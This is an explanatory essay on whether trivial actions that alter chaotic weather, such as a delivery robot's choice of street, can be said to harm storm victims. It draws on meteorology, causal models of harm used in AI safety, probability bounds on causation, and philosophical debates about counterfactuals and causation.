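# Attributing harm to actions when small disturbances change distant events

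## How small disturbances change which later events occur

In a chaotic system such as the Earth's atmosphere, a very small change now alters which events happen later. Nearly everything people and machines do changes the air a little, so nearly every action changes which storms form months later and whom they kill. Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers have had to deal with this because a natural definition of harm is making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, and by that definition nearly every action harms many people.

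A delivery robot can reach a customer by Mill Street or Canal Street, which are equally long and equally safe. It takes Mill Street and delivers the parcel without harming anyone along the way. But it pushes air aside and leaves a little heat behind as it moves, and some months later the weather all over the world differs from what would have followed the other route. A cyclone drowns forty people on one coast. If the robot had taken Canal Street, that cyclone would not have formed, but another would have drowned about as many people somewhere else. On the simple definition, the choice of street harmed forty people and saved about forty, and the same is true of every other trip that any robot made that day. Yet nobody could have known which street would lead to which storm, and neither street made deadly storms more likely. An action can change which events occur without changing how probable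 such events are, and most attempts to solve the puzzle rely on that distinction in some form.

Any comparison of this kind needs a baseline, the alternative action with which we compare the actual one. The baseline here is taking the other street, though it is often doing nothing. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened under the baseline.

Engineers who want to keep an AI system from doing damage make similar comparisons. Some would give the system a world model, a mathematical description that predicts the effects of its actions, and a safety specification, a formal statement of which predicted outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. Others would add an impact measure, a penalty in the system's objective for changing the world more than its task requires. If these tools count every storm that would have gone differently, the robot has no safe option, whether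 it takes either street or stands still.

### Sensitive dependence and the doubling of errors

A system has sensitive dependence when tiny differences in its present state grow until its later states differ completely. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came upon this property in 1961 while re-running a weather program with a dozen variables. He entered one value as .506, where the first run had used .506127, and the program produced very different weather (Campbell, 2025, *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon—but not how you think*).

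While a difference is still small, it grows in proportion to its own size, so a doubling time describes it well. If it starts at size δ₀ and doubles every d days, it reaches size Δ after

T = d × log₂(Δ/δ₀) days.

Suppose the robot's disturbance starts at one ten-billionth of full size, where full size means the difference between two weather maps picked at random from the same season. Ten billion is slightly more than 2 to the power of 33, so the disturbance must double about 33 times to reach full size. At two days per doubling, that takes about 66 days. A disturbance a thousand times weaker needs only ten more doublings, or 20 more days, so the starting size matters little.

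The example's two-day doubling time is a round number chosen for illustration. In *Predictability* (1972), the talk that made the butterfly famous, Lorenz put the doubling time at about three days for small errors in the coarse structure of the weather, the part that ordinary weather stations measure. An estimate from large-scale circulation models is five days, which *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) treats as only an upper limit for smaller structures. With these doubling times, the example would take about 100 and 166 days respectively. But the robot first disturbs eddies about a metre across, and errors in small structures grow much faster. Lorenz gave a doubling time of hours or less for errors in the positions of single clouds, and thought, with less confidence, that such errors produce appreciable errors in the coarse structure after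 a day or so.

In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024), the climate physicist Tim Palmer describes a hypothetical forecasting model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and gives good forecasts for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model represent smaller structures, but errors in these structures double twice as fast, so the forecast gains only three and a half days. Each further halving adds half as many days as the one before, so even infinitely many halvings would extend the forecast to only 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days.

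*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect with a growth rate that depends on the size of the disturbance. Among the eddies that pass energy from large to small, a difference in wind speed δ grows at a rate of about ε/δ², where ε is the rate at which the flow loses energy to friction. The time it takes to grow from δ₀ to Δ is then proportional to Δ² − δ₀². Once δ₀ is much smaller than Δ, shrinking it further barely changes this time. So 66 days is probably too long for the robot, and a few weeks may be enough.

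Lorenz pointed out in his talk that if one flap of a butterfly's wings can help to set off a tornado, so can every other flap by that butterfly and by millions of others, and so can the actions of more powerful creatures, including humans. He added that a flap can equally well prevent a tornado. He proposed that over the years such disturbances make tornadoes neither more nor less frequent, and at most change the sequence in which they occur. He thought the evidence that the atmosphere is unstable to small disturbances was overwhelming, but he left open whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. The butterfly's influence begins in a very small volume and might spread only through turbulent air. Brazil and Texas also lie in opposite hemispheres, and the influence might be unable to cross the equator.

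### Running the same century thirty times

Lorenz also recognized that observation alone cannot settle the question, because someone who disturbs the real atmosphere never learns what it would have done undisturbed. Simulations allow a comparison of the disturbed and undisturbed cases. Climate scientists now routinely make this comparison with an ensemble, which is many runs of one model from slightly different starting states.

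The best-known example comes from *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project* (Kay, Deser and colleagues, 2015), which describes thirty runs of one climate model up to the year 2100. For twenty-eight of them, the researchers took the state the first run had reached on 1 January 1920 and altered the air temperatures by about 10⁻¹⁴ kelvin, the level at which the computer rounds its numbers. The atmosphere has a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, and it takes about 1,000 joules to warm a kilogram of air by one kelvin. Counting increases and decreases alike, the changes therefore total around 50 million joules for the entire globe, roughly the energy in a litre and a half of petrol.

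The simulations differed at the start only by rounding error, but within weeks each had its own weather. Their long-term regional temperature trends also diverged, with changes large enough that a farmer or an insurer would call them changes in climate. Between 1979 and 2012, winters on the East Coast of the United States warmed by about 3 kelvin in one run and cooled by about 3 kelvin in another. Much of Eurasia cooled by nearly 2 kelvin in one run and warmed by about 3 kelvin in another.

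Some of the initial speed of divergence comes from the software. The model's radiation code seeds its random number generator with the last digits of the air pressure, so a rounding-level change immediately changes the random sequence. The ensemble is therefore better evidence about what happens after histories have diverged than about how fast they diverge in the real atmosphere.

*Internal variability of North Atlantic tropical cyclones* (Done, Bruyère and colleagues, 2014) reports repeated simulations of the 1998 Atlantic hurricane season from different starting conditions. The runs produced as few as 6 storms and as many as 12, according to *Nature's roadblock to hurricane prediction*, an article from the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research. This is consistent with what Lorenz said about frequency, because counts can vary by chance while the underlying odds stay the same.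 Twenty tosses of a fair coin, for example, may give 7 heads or 13.

A world model can lack sensitive dependence even where the world has it. Palmer describes a 2023 experiment by the atmospheric scientists Tobias Selz and George Craig, who took pairs of forecasts that started slightly apart and cut the starting difference by a factor of 1,000. The small differences grew quickly in physics-based models, and faster at high resolution. They did not grow in Pangu, an AI model trained on past weather data. Palmer's explanation is that real observations already contain small-scale errors about as large as they can get, so the training data never show such errors growing. A robot relying on such a model would predict the same storms whichever street it took.

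### Why single histories diverge and probabilities converge

Stirring a drop of ink into a glass of water illustrates two features of chaos. Two specks of ink that began side by side soon lie far apart, while the ink as a whole spreads until the water is evenly grey and nobody can tell from the colour where the drop went in. The philosopher of science Brett Park uses this example, which goes back to the physicist J. Willard Gibbs, to explain the butterfly effect in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*.

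In Park's version the glass stands for all the possible states of the weather. A speck of ink is one exact state, down to the position of every particle. The drop is a coarse description, such as "the robot took Mill Street", which lumps together a great many exact states that differ only in finer detail. The separation of the specks is sensitive dependence. The even spreading of the drop is mixing, the property by which a chaotic system loses all trace of a coarse description of its past, so that later events have the same probabilities whatever that past was. In symbols, for any earlier event A and any later event B,

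P(B at time t | A at time 0) → P(B) as t grows.

So a given coast has practically the same chance of a cyclone on a given day next year whichever street the robot takes. Park shows that this holds even if everything else in the world stays exactly the same and only the small event itself varies. The robot could drive down Mill Street in countless slightly different ways, such as a millimetre further left or very slightly faster. Some of these lead to the cyclone and others don't, and they are so finely mixed that any ordinary range of them contains both in a stable proportion. That proportion is practically the same for Canal Street. But the robot drove in one exact way, and in that case the choice of street may well have determined whether the cyclone came.

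The probabilities become strictly equal only after infinite time. In practice, a weaker claim holds, which the philosopher Charlotte Werndl defends in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?* (2013). Events far enough in the past are approximately irrelevant to the probability of a prediction, however precise the prediction has to be. The time required depends on the physical system. It is weeks for the atmosphere, but Kay and colleagues note that the deepest ocean can carry the effects of its starting state for up to several thousand years. Park's argument also assumes that the weather is at least approximately chaotic in the mathematical sense. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but no one has derived it from the full equations of the atmosphere.

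Mixing also explains why climate stays predictable when weather does not. Climate is the statistics of weather, such as its averages, its ranges and how often storms come. These statistics depend much less on the exact starting state than on lasting conditions such as the amount of sunlight and greenhouse gas. In the CESM ensemble, rounding errors changed which winters were cold, but all thirty runs followed the same high-emissions scenario and warmed by about 5 kelvin by 2100, with a spread of only 0.4 kelvin.

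An action can therefore affect later storms in two ways. The robot's push on the air changes which storms occur. If one street were longer, and the extra electricity came from burning coal, the trip would also add a trace of carbon dioxide. That would change the probability of storms by an amount far too small to measure, and the mixing would not erase that change.

### Whether a real butterfly could do it

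Scientists disagree about whether something as small as a butterfly can start this process. Replying to Palmer's article in Physics Today, Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) argued in *Butterfly effects* that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas. They accept that solutions of the equations of motion depend sensitively on their starting point, but treat that as a separate matter. Their objection is that viscosity turns the smallest motions of air into heat, and that it dominates at scales from about 0.1 to 10 millimetres. A wing flap stirs air on a scale of about 10 millimetres, so its energy is lost almost at once, according to the excerpts from their longer paper in *Can a Butterfly in Brazil Really Cause a Tornado in Texas?*.

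Palmer replied, in a paper also titled *Butterfly effects* (2024), that this is plausible but heuristic, since nobody had proved or disproved the effect. He cited *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (2024), in which Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues asked whether the random motion of molecules alone could make a turbulent flow unpredictable. No computer can yet simulate the full equations for flows as turbulent as the lower atmosphere, so they used a shell model, which keeps a single velocity variable for each size of eddy. In the model, molecular noise spread from the smallest eddies to the largest in the time the largest take to turn over a few times. Their figures for air near the ground imply that eddies a kilometre across become random in about 17 minutes. They say it is an open question whether real fluids behave this way.

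More recent simulations address the objection about friction. In the shell model that Valadão, Aurell and colleagues used, a disturbance smaller than the smallest eddies does shrink at first, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, and then grows exponentially. They conclude that the literal butterfly effect is theoretically possible, although the disturbance may first become too small to distinguish from thermal noise. Valadão, Cencini and colleagues (2026), in *Growth of small localized perturbations in Surface Quasi-Geostrophic turbulence*, found a similar initial decline in a two-dimensional model of atmospheric flow. Disturbances in the stretched flow between vortices usually recovered quickly, while those inside a vortex tended to stay trapped there and shrink for much longer before they grew. This is close to Lorenz's guess that a butterfly's influence depends on the air around it.

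These models are simplified, and nobody has done the experiment in real air. Still, they weaken the argument from friction, because they show that a disturbance can fade at first and grow later. Another problem with that argument is that heat is the motion of molecules, so after viscosity turns a flap into heat, the molecules still move differently from how they would have without the flap. If Bandak and colleagues are right about molecular noise, that difference is enough to change later events.

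The two camps are closer than the exchange suggests. Campbell quotes Pielke as answering the butterfly question with "a categorical NO", but Shen, one of the coauthors, describes the effect as a metaphor that science has neither proven nor disproven. That is close to Palmer's position. The University of Washington's *For weather forecasting, precise observations matter more than butterflies* (2016) is about what limits forecasts in practice, which is a different question. Lorenz said in 1972 that forecasters' errors came mainly from poor observation of large patterns. Even if that is true, next season's storms could still depend on what a butterfly does today.

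For the puzzle about harm, it hardly matters whether Palmer or Pielke is right. If Palmer is right, the robot's trip is more than enough to change distant weather. If Pielke is right, disturbances below some threshold die out. He and his coauthors do not know where that threshold lies, only that it must be well above 10 millimetres and that a thunderstorm in Brazil is large enough to affect distant weather. A delivery robot moves air on the scale of a metre, for minutes at a time. If even that is too little, the example would need a lorry or an airliner instead, and people routinely choose routes for those for minor reasons too. The robot can also change later events without affecting the weather. It may hold up a car at a crossing, and small delays in traffic, or in when a couple conceives a child, change later lives whether or not small air movements die out.

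## Harm defined as a comparison with what would otherwise have happened

On what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, an action or event harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. According to *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022), this account has become a main contender among theories of harm.

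This definition has clear appeal. A surgeon who cuts a patient open to remove a tumour does not harm her overall, because she would have been worse off with the tumour. A thief harms a victim who never notices the theft, because the victim would otherwise have had more money. The definition needs no list of bad things, since anything that makes a life go better or worse can enter the comparison. The size of a harm is the gap between how well off the person is and how well off she would otherwise have been, and engineers can put a quantity of that kind into an AI system's objective.

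The philosopher Ben Bradley used Batman to illustrate two difficulties that he considers very serious. The first is what philosophers call preemption. Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. In the second story, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but keeps them for himself. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, although Batman merely failed to do him a favour. Bradley concluded that the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved notions should replace it.

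Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, responds to both of these objections and three others. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* revises the account, tracing several of the objections to the single mistake of evaluating every act by the same criterion when only some alternatives matter to the question at hand. That revision seems unlikely to help with the robot, since Canal Street is plainly a relevant alternative to Mill Street.

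### Putting harm into a formula

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) formulates the comparative account so that an AI system could calculate harm. The paper's example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but doctors favour Treatment 1 because it doesn't kill any patients.

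To capture the difference, Richens and his coauthors use a structural causal model. This is a set of equations that determine every outcome from the action and some unobserved background factors, such as whatever it is about a patient's body that decides how she responds to a drug. Changing the action while keeping the background factors the same gives the counterfactual outcome. In a slightly simplified form, the harm done by an action a that led to outcome y is

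h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}.

Here ā is the baseline, the sum runs over every outcome y* that could have followed the baseline, and U measures how well off the person is. The first factor is the probability that y* would have followed the baseline, given what actually happened. The second is how much better off the person would have been under y*, or zero if she would have been no better off. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

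If U is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies under the treatment and would have lived without it. This is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. The 0.1 is correct if Treatment 2 kills a random fifth of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated (0.2 × 0.5). If it killed only patients who would have died anyway, the survival rates would be the same but its harm would be zero.

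Richens and colleagues also proved that the gain in expected utility from an action, compared with the baseline, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. A system that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of harm in return for slightly more benefit. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty and have the system maximize

V = U − λh,

where λ sets how averse the system is to doing harm. With λ = 10, it accepts one unit of expected harm only in return for at least eleven units of expected benefit. They tried this on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with no drug as the baseline. Setting λ to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. Near the dose with the greatest average effect, giving up 2% of that effect removed 90% of the harm.

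A further theorem shows that, under fairly weak conditions, an ordinary reward that depends only on actions and their outcomes cannot guarantee the same caution. For any such reward, the environment could change in a way that makes the system choose needlessly harmful actions, even if engineers retrain it afterwards. If the comparative account of harm is right, a system needs counterfactuals to avoid harm reliably.

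### A default level of well-being

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes a different definition, which deals with Bradley's cases directly. It includes a default utility, a level of well-being against which to judge the person's outcome. An action harms a person if her outcome is below the default and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. It *strictly* harms her if, in addition, the alternative would not have left her worse off.

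Under their test for causation, we consider what would have happened without the action, but we may hold some facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, since he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. Robin has no claim to golf clubs, so his default is having none, and he is no worse off than that. If he were Batman's long-serving caddy and had received a set every season, the default would be different, and Batman would have harmed him by not giving him one.

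The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In their main example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing, which would have injured Bob more severely. By that comparison, the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him. Bob compares it with alerting him in time to swerve, and by that comparison the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and his coauthors try to clarify what such disputes are about, not to settle them.

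The two groups have criticized each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues point out that under Richens's formula, the baseline action does no harm, whatever happens next. If the baseline is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them and triggers a rare, severe allergic reaction has done no harm by this formula. Richens and his coauthors reply that Beckers's definition also gives odd results, and that it is too hard to compute except in small models whose variables take only a few values. They could not have used it for their drug doses, which vary continuously.

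Adding a default utility and a better test for causation does not solve the problem of the storm. Suppose a woman drowns in the cyclone that followed the robot's trip down Mill Street. Being alive is a reasonable default, and she has fallen below it. She would have lived if the robot had taken Canal Street, so the choice of street passes even the simplest test for causation, and nothing worse would have happened to her otherwise. By this definition, the robot has strictly harmed her. A modeller could avoid this result by leaving the weather out of the model, and Beckers and his coauthors do expect practical models to be small. But the definition has no rule for what to leave out, and a model without weather would also miss the harm done by someone who actually made storms more likely.

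*Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper by the same three researchers, extends the definition to cover how much harm an action does. The researchers argue that simply adding up small probabilities of harm to many people is not always appropriate. In the robot's case, much can depend on whether those probabilities are added.

### What chaos does to the measure

Suppose that storms kill a person on some coast with probability p in a given year. Because of mixing, p is practically the same whether the robot takes Mill Street or Canal Street. Some weeks after the trip, the two possible histories have also drifted so far apart that what happens to her in one gives practically no information about what happens to her in the other. The two outcomes are then independent, and their probabilities multiply:

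P(she dies after the action and would have lived under the baseline) = p × (1 − p).

The probability that she lives and would have died under the baseline is also p(1 − p). The formula is the same whether the action is a trip down another street, a sneeze or a decision to wait five minutes.

If ten million people each face a yearly storm risk of one in a million, storms kill ten of them in an average year under either choice. The expected number who die but would have lived under the baseline is

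10,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.999999 = 9.99999.

So the action "kills" about ten people and saves about ten. Almost everyone who dies in a storm that year would have survived under the baseline.

Independence is a stronger assumption than mixing. Mixing means that the probability of a later event in each history no longer depends on how that history began. Independence also requires that the later events in the two histories be uncorrelated, even though the histories began almost alike. They are never completely uncorrelated, because both histories share slow conditions such as ocean temperature. In a year with a warm Atlantic, for example, p is higher in both. Strictly, one should calculate p(1 − p) for each state of the slow conditions and average the results, but with risks as small as one in a million this changes almost nothing.

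Richens and colleagues' measure works when the background factors keep the two histories correlated. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant finds a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned. The trade does no harm, because the market does the same thing with or without it. But if the trade disturbs the market slightly, and by the end of the year prices are unrelated to what they would otherwise have been, her two possible returns are independent draws, averaging $110 with the trade and $100 without it. The expected harm rises from zero to about $52, and the expected benefit from $10 to about $62. The trade is still worth $10 on average, but any assistant with λ above 0.2 would turn it down.

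This causes two kinds of failure in a system that tries to avoid harm. One is that the penalty for storms is the same for every departure from the baseline, so the system can't use it to choose among them. Suppose a third route passes a school and adds one chance in a thousand of killing a child. Its expected harm is 10.001 deaths, against 10 for any other departure. The system could in principle detect this difference. But if it estimates harm by simulation, storm deaths would vary by about three from one simulated year to the next, even if people died independently of one another. The system would need about ten million simulated years for each route to reduce the error in the average to a thousandth of a death.

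The other failure is that any departure from the baseline incurs a large penalty. If the robot takes the baseline route, the actual and counterfactual histories are identical, so its harm is exactly zero. If it takes the other street and λ is 10, the penalty is equivalent to a hundred deaths. The system would therefore reject even actions that plainly save lives. For example, suppose a storm-warning service would cut deaths from ten a year to five, and the baseline is not to set it up. Setting it up also changes the weather, so practically all of the five who still die would otherwise have lived. The expected harm is five deaths and the expected benefit is ten lives saved, for a net gain of five lives. With λ = 10, the penalty is equivalent to fifty deaths, so the system would not set up the service.

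Subtracting the benefits from the harms cancels out the storm deaths, but it also cancels out the difference between the two treatments. Benefit minus harm is the gain in expected utility, which is the same for both treatments even though Treatment 2 kills a fifth of its patients and the other kills none. A better measure would have to exclude the storm deaths but still count the patients whom Treatment 2 kills.

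### How much data can reveal

The p(1 − p) formula assumes that the two histories are independent. One might hope to replace this assumption with evidence, but experiments cannot supply it, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without an action. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), worked out exactly how much they can establish. Let p₁ be the probability of death under the action and p₀ the probability under the baseline. The probability that a person dies under the action but would have lived under the baseline then satisfies

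max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ P(the action made the difference) ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

Suppose the action raises the risk of death from 1.0% to 1.2%. The probability that it made the difference lies anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. Under independence it is 0.012 × 0.99, or 1.188%, close to the top of the range. For 100,000 people, the possibilities look like this:

| How the two histories are related | Die, but would have lived | Live, but would have died | Net increase in deaths |
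|---|---|---|---|
| The action saves nobody | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| The outcomes are independent | 1,188 | 988 | 200 |
| Nobody dies in both histories | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 |

An experiment would show 1,200 deaths in one group and 1,000 in the other in all three cases. The bounds are sharp, meaning they cannot be tightened without further assumptions or another kind of data. Data collected outside experiments can sometimes narrow the range, but not when the choice of action is unrelated to how people would fare, as with a robot's choice of street. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) has since proved a single theorem that gives sharp bounds for any number of discrete actions and outcomes.

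Only the lower bound equals the net increase in deaths. Epidemiologists often treat this figure, which they call the risk difference, as the probability that an exposure made the difference. Tian and Pearl show that this requires assuming the exposure never saves anyone, which they call monotonicity, or "no prevention". That assumption may be fair for a poison, but in a chaotic world it fails for every action, because any action that changes the weather prevents almost as many deaths as it brings about.

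The same gap appears when we ask how likely it is that a particular victim who died would have lived under the baseline. If the risk of death is 1.2% with the robot's action and 1.0% under the baseline, the data are consistent with any probability from one in six to one, and under independence the probability is 99%. When the robot's action does not change the risk at all, the lower bound falls to zero, but under independence a storm victim would still almost certainly have lived if the robot had taken the other street.

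### Computing the history that did not happen

A sufficiently good model of the world might settle which people an action killed, even if statistics cannot. The standard method for working out what would otherwise have happened has three steps. In *abduction*, the system uses what it observed to infer the unobserved background factors. In *action*, it changes the part of the model that represents the choice being varied. In *prediction*, it runs the altered model forward with the inferred background factors. For the robot, this means reconstructing the air as it was on the morning of the trip, along with every later influence on it, then moving the simulated robot to Canal Street and simulating the following months.

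Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025), in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, tested this method on three small systems whose true equations they knew. Lorenz's three-variable model of convection in the atmosphere and the simpler Rössler system are both chaotic. The third system, logistic growth, is not chaotic and served as a control. It describes a population that levels off as it nears the most its environment can support.

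They first simulated each system with random disturbances to its motion and random errors in its measurements, trying four combinations of the two kinds of noise with variances from 0.01 to 9. An algorithm then used the noisy measurements to estimate the hidden states, the disturbances and the parameters of the equations. Next, they asked what would have happened if the system had started differently. For the two chaotic systems, they changed one starting value by 0.0001. For logistic growth, they doubled the starting population from 10 to 20.

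The predicted history of the Lorenz system diverged from the reference history after about 500 steps, even with the true parameters. It diverged after about 300 steps with estimated parameters, and after about 10 with parameters drawn at random from the range that fitted the data. The predictions for the Rössler system also diverged. The logistic predictions stayed close to the reference throughout, although the change to the starting point was 100,000 times larger.

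This test is harsher than necessary. The reference history has no random disturbances, whereas a true counterfactual would keep the disturbances that actually occurred and change only the starting point. So part of the divergence comes from comparing a disturbed system with an undisturbed one. But even with a fairer reference, any small error in the inferred disturbances would grow in the same way.

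The algorithm still reconstructed the *actual* history accurately in the same runs. It could do so because new measurements keep correcting an estimate of what really happened, whereas nobody can take measurements in a history that did not happen. A world model can therefore track the weather very well and still be useless for finding out whom the robot would have drowned by taking Canal Street. Aalaila and colleagues conclude that observing the original system gives no simple way to judge how reliable counterfactual predictions are.

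A related problem arises in Markov decision processes, models in which a system moves step by step from one state to another, with probabilities that depend only on its current state and the action taken. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, studied what happens when one observes a path through such a model and asks how it would have gone with other actions. Suppose a patient's blood sugar rises after a dose of insulin, which is unlikely. The rise is evidence about the background factors at that moment, and an estimate of what another dose would have done should take that evidence into account.

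An observation about a patient affects the counterfactual answer only while the actual and counterfactual paths have possible next states in common. Kazemi and his coauthors proved, for a widely used type of model, that once the two paths have none in common, the observation has no effect and the counterfactual probabilities are identical to a plain forecast for anyone in the counterfactual situation. The user still believes that the answer is about this particular patient.

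Mixing has a similar effect on weather models, although they do not divide up as neatly. What we know about the actual storm eventually becomes irrelevant to whether the drowned woman would have lived had the robot taken Canal Street. The best answer is then that she would have had the ordinary chance of surviving, 1 − p. This is the same independence assumption as before, but here it results from trying to compute the counterfactual properly.

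Kazemi and colleagues treat the loss of influence as a fault to correct. When their algorithm searches for better courses of action, it removes those that lead to states on which the observed path has no influence. A looser version requires some influence only once every few steps. In tests on a grid world, an epidemic model and a model of sepsis, it still found optimal or nearly optimal courses of action. They aim to give useful advice about past decisions and do not apply the idea to harm. A measure of harm with the same restriction would leave out the storms, because by the time they form, the actual history no longer influences the alternative one.

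### Whether there is a fact to compute

The discussion so far has assumed that there is a definite alternative history, even though we don't know what it is. The philosopher Alan Hájek doubts that there usually is one. His draft book *Most Counterfactuals are False* (2014) argues that nearly every ordinary statement of the form "if X had happened, Y would have happened" is false.

Hájek's first argument is about chance. If a coin is never tossed, it is false that it would have landed heads if someone had tossed it, because it might have landed tails. The same is true of a coin heavily biased towards heads. Suppose a 99.9999% chance of heads were enough to make it true that the coin *would* land heads. The same reasoning would apply to every toss in a series of 100 million, so all of them would land heads. Yet we should expect about a hundred tails, and the chance of getting none is less than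 one in 10⁴³. Hájek concludes that no chance short of certainty makes such a statement true. Since quantum mechanics appears to leave some chance in almost everything, he thinks even "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false.

Hájek's second argument works even if the world is deterministic. "If I were to jump" covers an enormous range of exact starting conditions, and a few of them lead to something bizarre. He compares it with "if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy", which is false because of Baghdad and would still be false if Naples, Venice and Florence were added to the list. Similarly, "if the robot had taken Canal Street" covers countless slightly different trips. After most of them the drowned woman survives the year, but after about one in a million she drowns anyway. So by Hájek's standard it is false that she would have lived.

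Many philosophers would answer that we should consider only the trip most similar to what actually happened. This follows Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, for whom a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the most similar possible worlds where its condition is met. Hájek replies with a coin wired to a doomsday machine that destroys the world if the coin lands tails. A world where it lands heads is far more like ours, so the theory seems to imply that the coin would land heads if tossed, which is absurd. A defender can say that similarity after the toss should not count, but in Hájek's view this abandons much of what made the theory attractive. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, he also finds structural problems with both "the most" and "similar". The robot case adds another difficulty, because a millimetre's difference in its path down Canal Street changes who drowns,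 and our ordinary sense of similarity is far too coarse to pick out one path to the millimetre.

If, as Hájek argues, it is false that the woman would have lived, then on the comparative account the robot did not harm her. But by the same reasoning, a driver who runs over a pedestrian does not harm her either. It is false that she would have lived if he had braked, because a falling branch might have killed her a moment later. Hájek thinks it can be reasonable to assert such counterfactuals even though they are false. But almost no action would count as harmful on a definition that requires them to be true.

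Hájek does accept some counterfactuals as true. Many are trivial because the condition guarantees the consequence, as in the claim that if he were in Australia, he would be in Australia or Morocco. Two less trivial kinds matter for the robot. In a deterministic world, a counterfactual can be true if its condition is precise enough, though for the robot this would mean specifying a trip in impossible detail. A counterfactual can also be true if its consequence is a probability. For example, it may well be true that if the robot had taken Canal Street, the woman would have had a 99.9999% chance of surviving the year's storms.

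The robot still counts as having harmed the woman if we use a probability only for what would otherwise have happened. She is dead, and she would otherwise have had a 99.9999% chance of being alive, so by this comparison she has lost almost a whole life. The loss disappears only if we also replace her actual death with her chance of dying once the robot had chosen Mill Street, which was one in a million, the same as it would have been on Canal Street.

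## Whether a trivial action causes the storm that would not have occurred without it

A driver who runs over a pedestrian causes a death, while a robot that turned into Mill Street months before a cyclone seems not to have caused one. Whether this clears the robot of the woman's death depends on what a cause is. Philosophers have two main accounts of causation, and they give opposite answers for the storm. A cause may be something without which the effect would not have occurred, or something that makes the effect more likely.

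In everyday cases, an action that makes an event more likely is usually also one without which the event would not have occurred, and vice versa. When only one of these holds, it is often because the action and the event are merely correlated. A rooster crows shortly before sunrise, so a crow makes it more likely that the sun is about to rise, but silencing the rooster would not prevent the sunrise. Park argues that the butterfly effect is the opposite case, which philosophers had hardly studied. Without the flap of the butterfly's wings, the tornado would very probably not have occurred, yet the flap did not make it any more likely.

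### How a storm can depend on a trip that did not make it more likely

Park calls the exact way something happened a micro-event. A macro-event, such as the robot's taking Mill Street, covers many micro-events. Park assumes throughout that the world is deterministic, so the robot's exact path and the exact state of everything else together determine whether the cyclone comes.

The choice of street alone does not determine whether the storm occurs, because of mixing. Park illustrates mixing in an earlier draft with the baker's map, a chaotic system simple enough to work out by hand. Its state is a point in a square with sides of length 1. At each step, a baker rolls the square out to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left.

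Whether a point will be in the top half of the square after n steps depends only on x, its starting distance from the left edge. The point ends up in the top half if the nth binary digit of x is 1. The starting points that end up there therefore form vertical stripes, each 1/2ⁿ wide, with gaps of the same width between them.

After two steps the stripes are a quarter as wide as the square, so anyone who can place the point to within a tenth of the square's width can choose the result. After eleven steps the stripes are 1/2048 as wide as the square. A band of starting points a hundredth wide then covers about ten stripes and ten gaps, so a point from that band has about a 50% chance of ending up on top, wherever the band lies. Yet moving any point sideways by 1/2048 would change its result. Choosing a street is like choosing a band, and the robot's exact path along the street is like a single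 point in the band.

The cyclone nevertheless depends on the trip, because cyclones are rare. If the chance of a cyclone on that coast that day is one in a thousand, about 999 in every 1,000 ways of taking Canal Street lead to no cyclone there. So if the robot had taken Canal Street, the cyclone very probably would not have occurred. Park counts this as counterfactual dependence. Even Hájek could accept the counterfactual, because it concerns only what would probably have happened. The case is one of *hypersensitive dependence*, in which an event would probably not have occurred without an action, although the action did not change its probability.

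Common events do not depend on the trip in this way. Park's example is sunshine in the Mojave Desert. A few of the robot's other possible paths would have led to cloud, but the sun would probably still have shone if the robot had taken a different path. So the answer depends on how we describe the outcome. This woman's drowning depends on the robot's choice of street, but somebody somewhere would have died in a storm that year whichever street it chose.

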